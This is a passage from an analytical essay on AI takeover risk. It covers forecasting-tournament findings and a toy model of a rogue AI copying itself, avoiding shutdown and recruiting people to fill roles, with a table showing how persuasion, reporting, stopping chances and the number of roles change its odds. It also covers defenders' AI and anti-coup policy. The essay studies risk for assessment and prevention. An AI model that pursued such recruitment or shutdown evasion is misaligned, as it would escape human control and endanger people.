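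One of the questions whose answer would most reduce the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups would mostly respond to different evidence, with sceptics moved most by lethal new technologies or AI visibly seeking power, and the worried group by progress or failure in alignment research.

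Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Recruitment isn't one of them, but the last overlaps with *d*, and the difficulty of killing everyone depends partly on how many people an AI would need. The sceptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The recruitment objection is itself a theoretical argument with several steps, so sceptics who share that distrust have reason to be careful with it.

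The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored predictions that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's views on long-term risk, so the record can't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. But both groups underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI achieved on four tests, and experts had given them 24.6%. This suggests that anyone relying on either group's sense of how fast AI is improving should expect *k* to fall sooner than they had thought.

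By the spring of 2026, superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about AI's progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave a median 80% chance that before 2100 most of the institute's panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The AI would have to outperform most professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These forecasts may also be too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

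*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The participants and questions differed from those in the 2023 study, so the sceptics in that study may not have changed their minds. The new panel still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a much larger one could happen, which is close to Bulldog's dispute with Harms about near misses.

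### Does everything depend on capability?

Many of these disagreements could come from a single disagreement about how capable AI will become. A more capable AI might be better at persuading people, which raises *s*, and its requests might look less suspicious, which lowers *r*. It might also be harder to shut down, which lowers *d*, and need fewer people, which lowers *k*. The next table starts again from 46% and shows a moderate change to each input.

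| Change | Chance of filling every role |
|---|---|
| Success rate doubles to 60% | 67% |
| Report rate halves to 2.5% | 67% |
| Stopping chance halves to 50% | 67% |
| Number of roles falls from 5 to 3 | 63% |
| All four changes | 94% |

No single change is decisive, but all four together cut the chance of failure from 54% to 6%. An assessor who varied the inputs one at a time would miss this combined effect. If capability drives all four, the sceptic and the defender could spend years arguing about report rates when their real disagreement is about how capable an AI to assume.

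The 2026 survey allows a rough test because experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the fast one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow scenario, and a 10% chance in the fast one, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

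A fivefold increase is large, but even assuming all that capability, the median expert still gives a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, so something else must matter too. Capable AI might turn out to be aligned, or people might keep it under control. The fast scenario also falls well short of Bostrom's superpowers, and a takeover need not kill anyone, so these forecasts can't rule out that a still more capable AI would almost always win. The 2023 study also suggests that capability isn't the only thing that matters. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

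The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A disagreement about "capability" can involve any of the first three, since people may mean different things by it, expect it at different times, or disagree about whether it leads to AI taking control. Someone who defines a sufficiently capable AI as one that could defeat humanity has settled the causal question by definition. Capability is useful as a deciding premise only if people define it by something they can check without first agreeing about takeover, such as which jobs an AI can do and how reliably.

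Defenders may have capable AI too. One critic of takeover stories imagines a world in which every rogue AI faces a thousand equally powerful safe ones. Making all of them smarter wouldn't help the rogue. Mowshowitz largely accepts this, and he regards stopping rival AIs as the crucial step in his plan because they could fight back. The step that divided his respondents most evenly was therefore about how capable an AI is compared with its opponents, which a forecast of AI progress alone can't settle.

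In the last example, the four changes raised the ratio from 6 to 48 and cut the roles to three. Suppose defenders' AI systems warn people about suspicious offers, which halves the success rate, and help investigators enough to make an approach four times as likely to end in a shutdown. The ratio returns to 6. The rogue AI's chance falls from 94% to 63%, which is still higher than the original 46% because machines still fill two of the original roles.

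Governments could bring some of them back. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from controlling a robot force big enough for a coup. These rules are aimed at human plotters, but requiring more people to agree would also give an AI more people to win over, which raises *k* in the formula.

Whether defenders can keep up is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues expect that once AI automates AI research, one developer might pull far ahead of everyone else, including those meant to check its systems. In 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with its Glasswing programme, which strengthened critical organisations' defences before a wider release of Mythos. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* praises the precedent but objects that it let a few private actors decide who could prepare. A head start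 would also do little good if the defenders' own systems were misaligned or had the same blind spots as the attacker's.

The order of events also matters. AI that helps people recognise and report suspicious requests is most useful while a rogue AI still needs to make them. If robots and automated offices remove the need for recruits before people have that help, *k* falls to zero, and improving the report rate or the stopping chance no longer changes the result.
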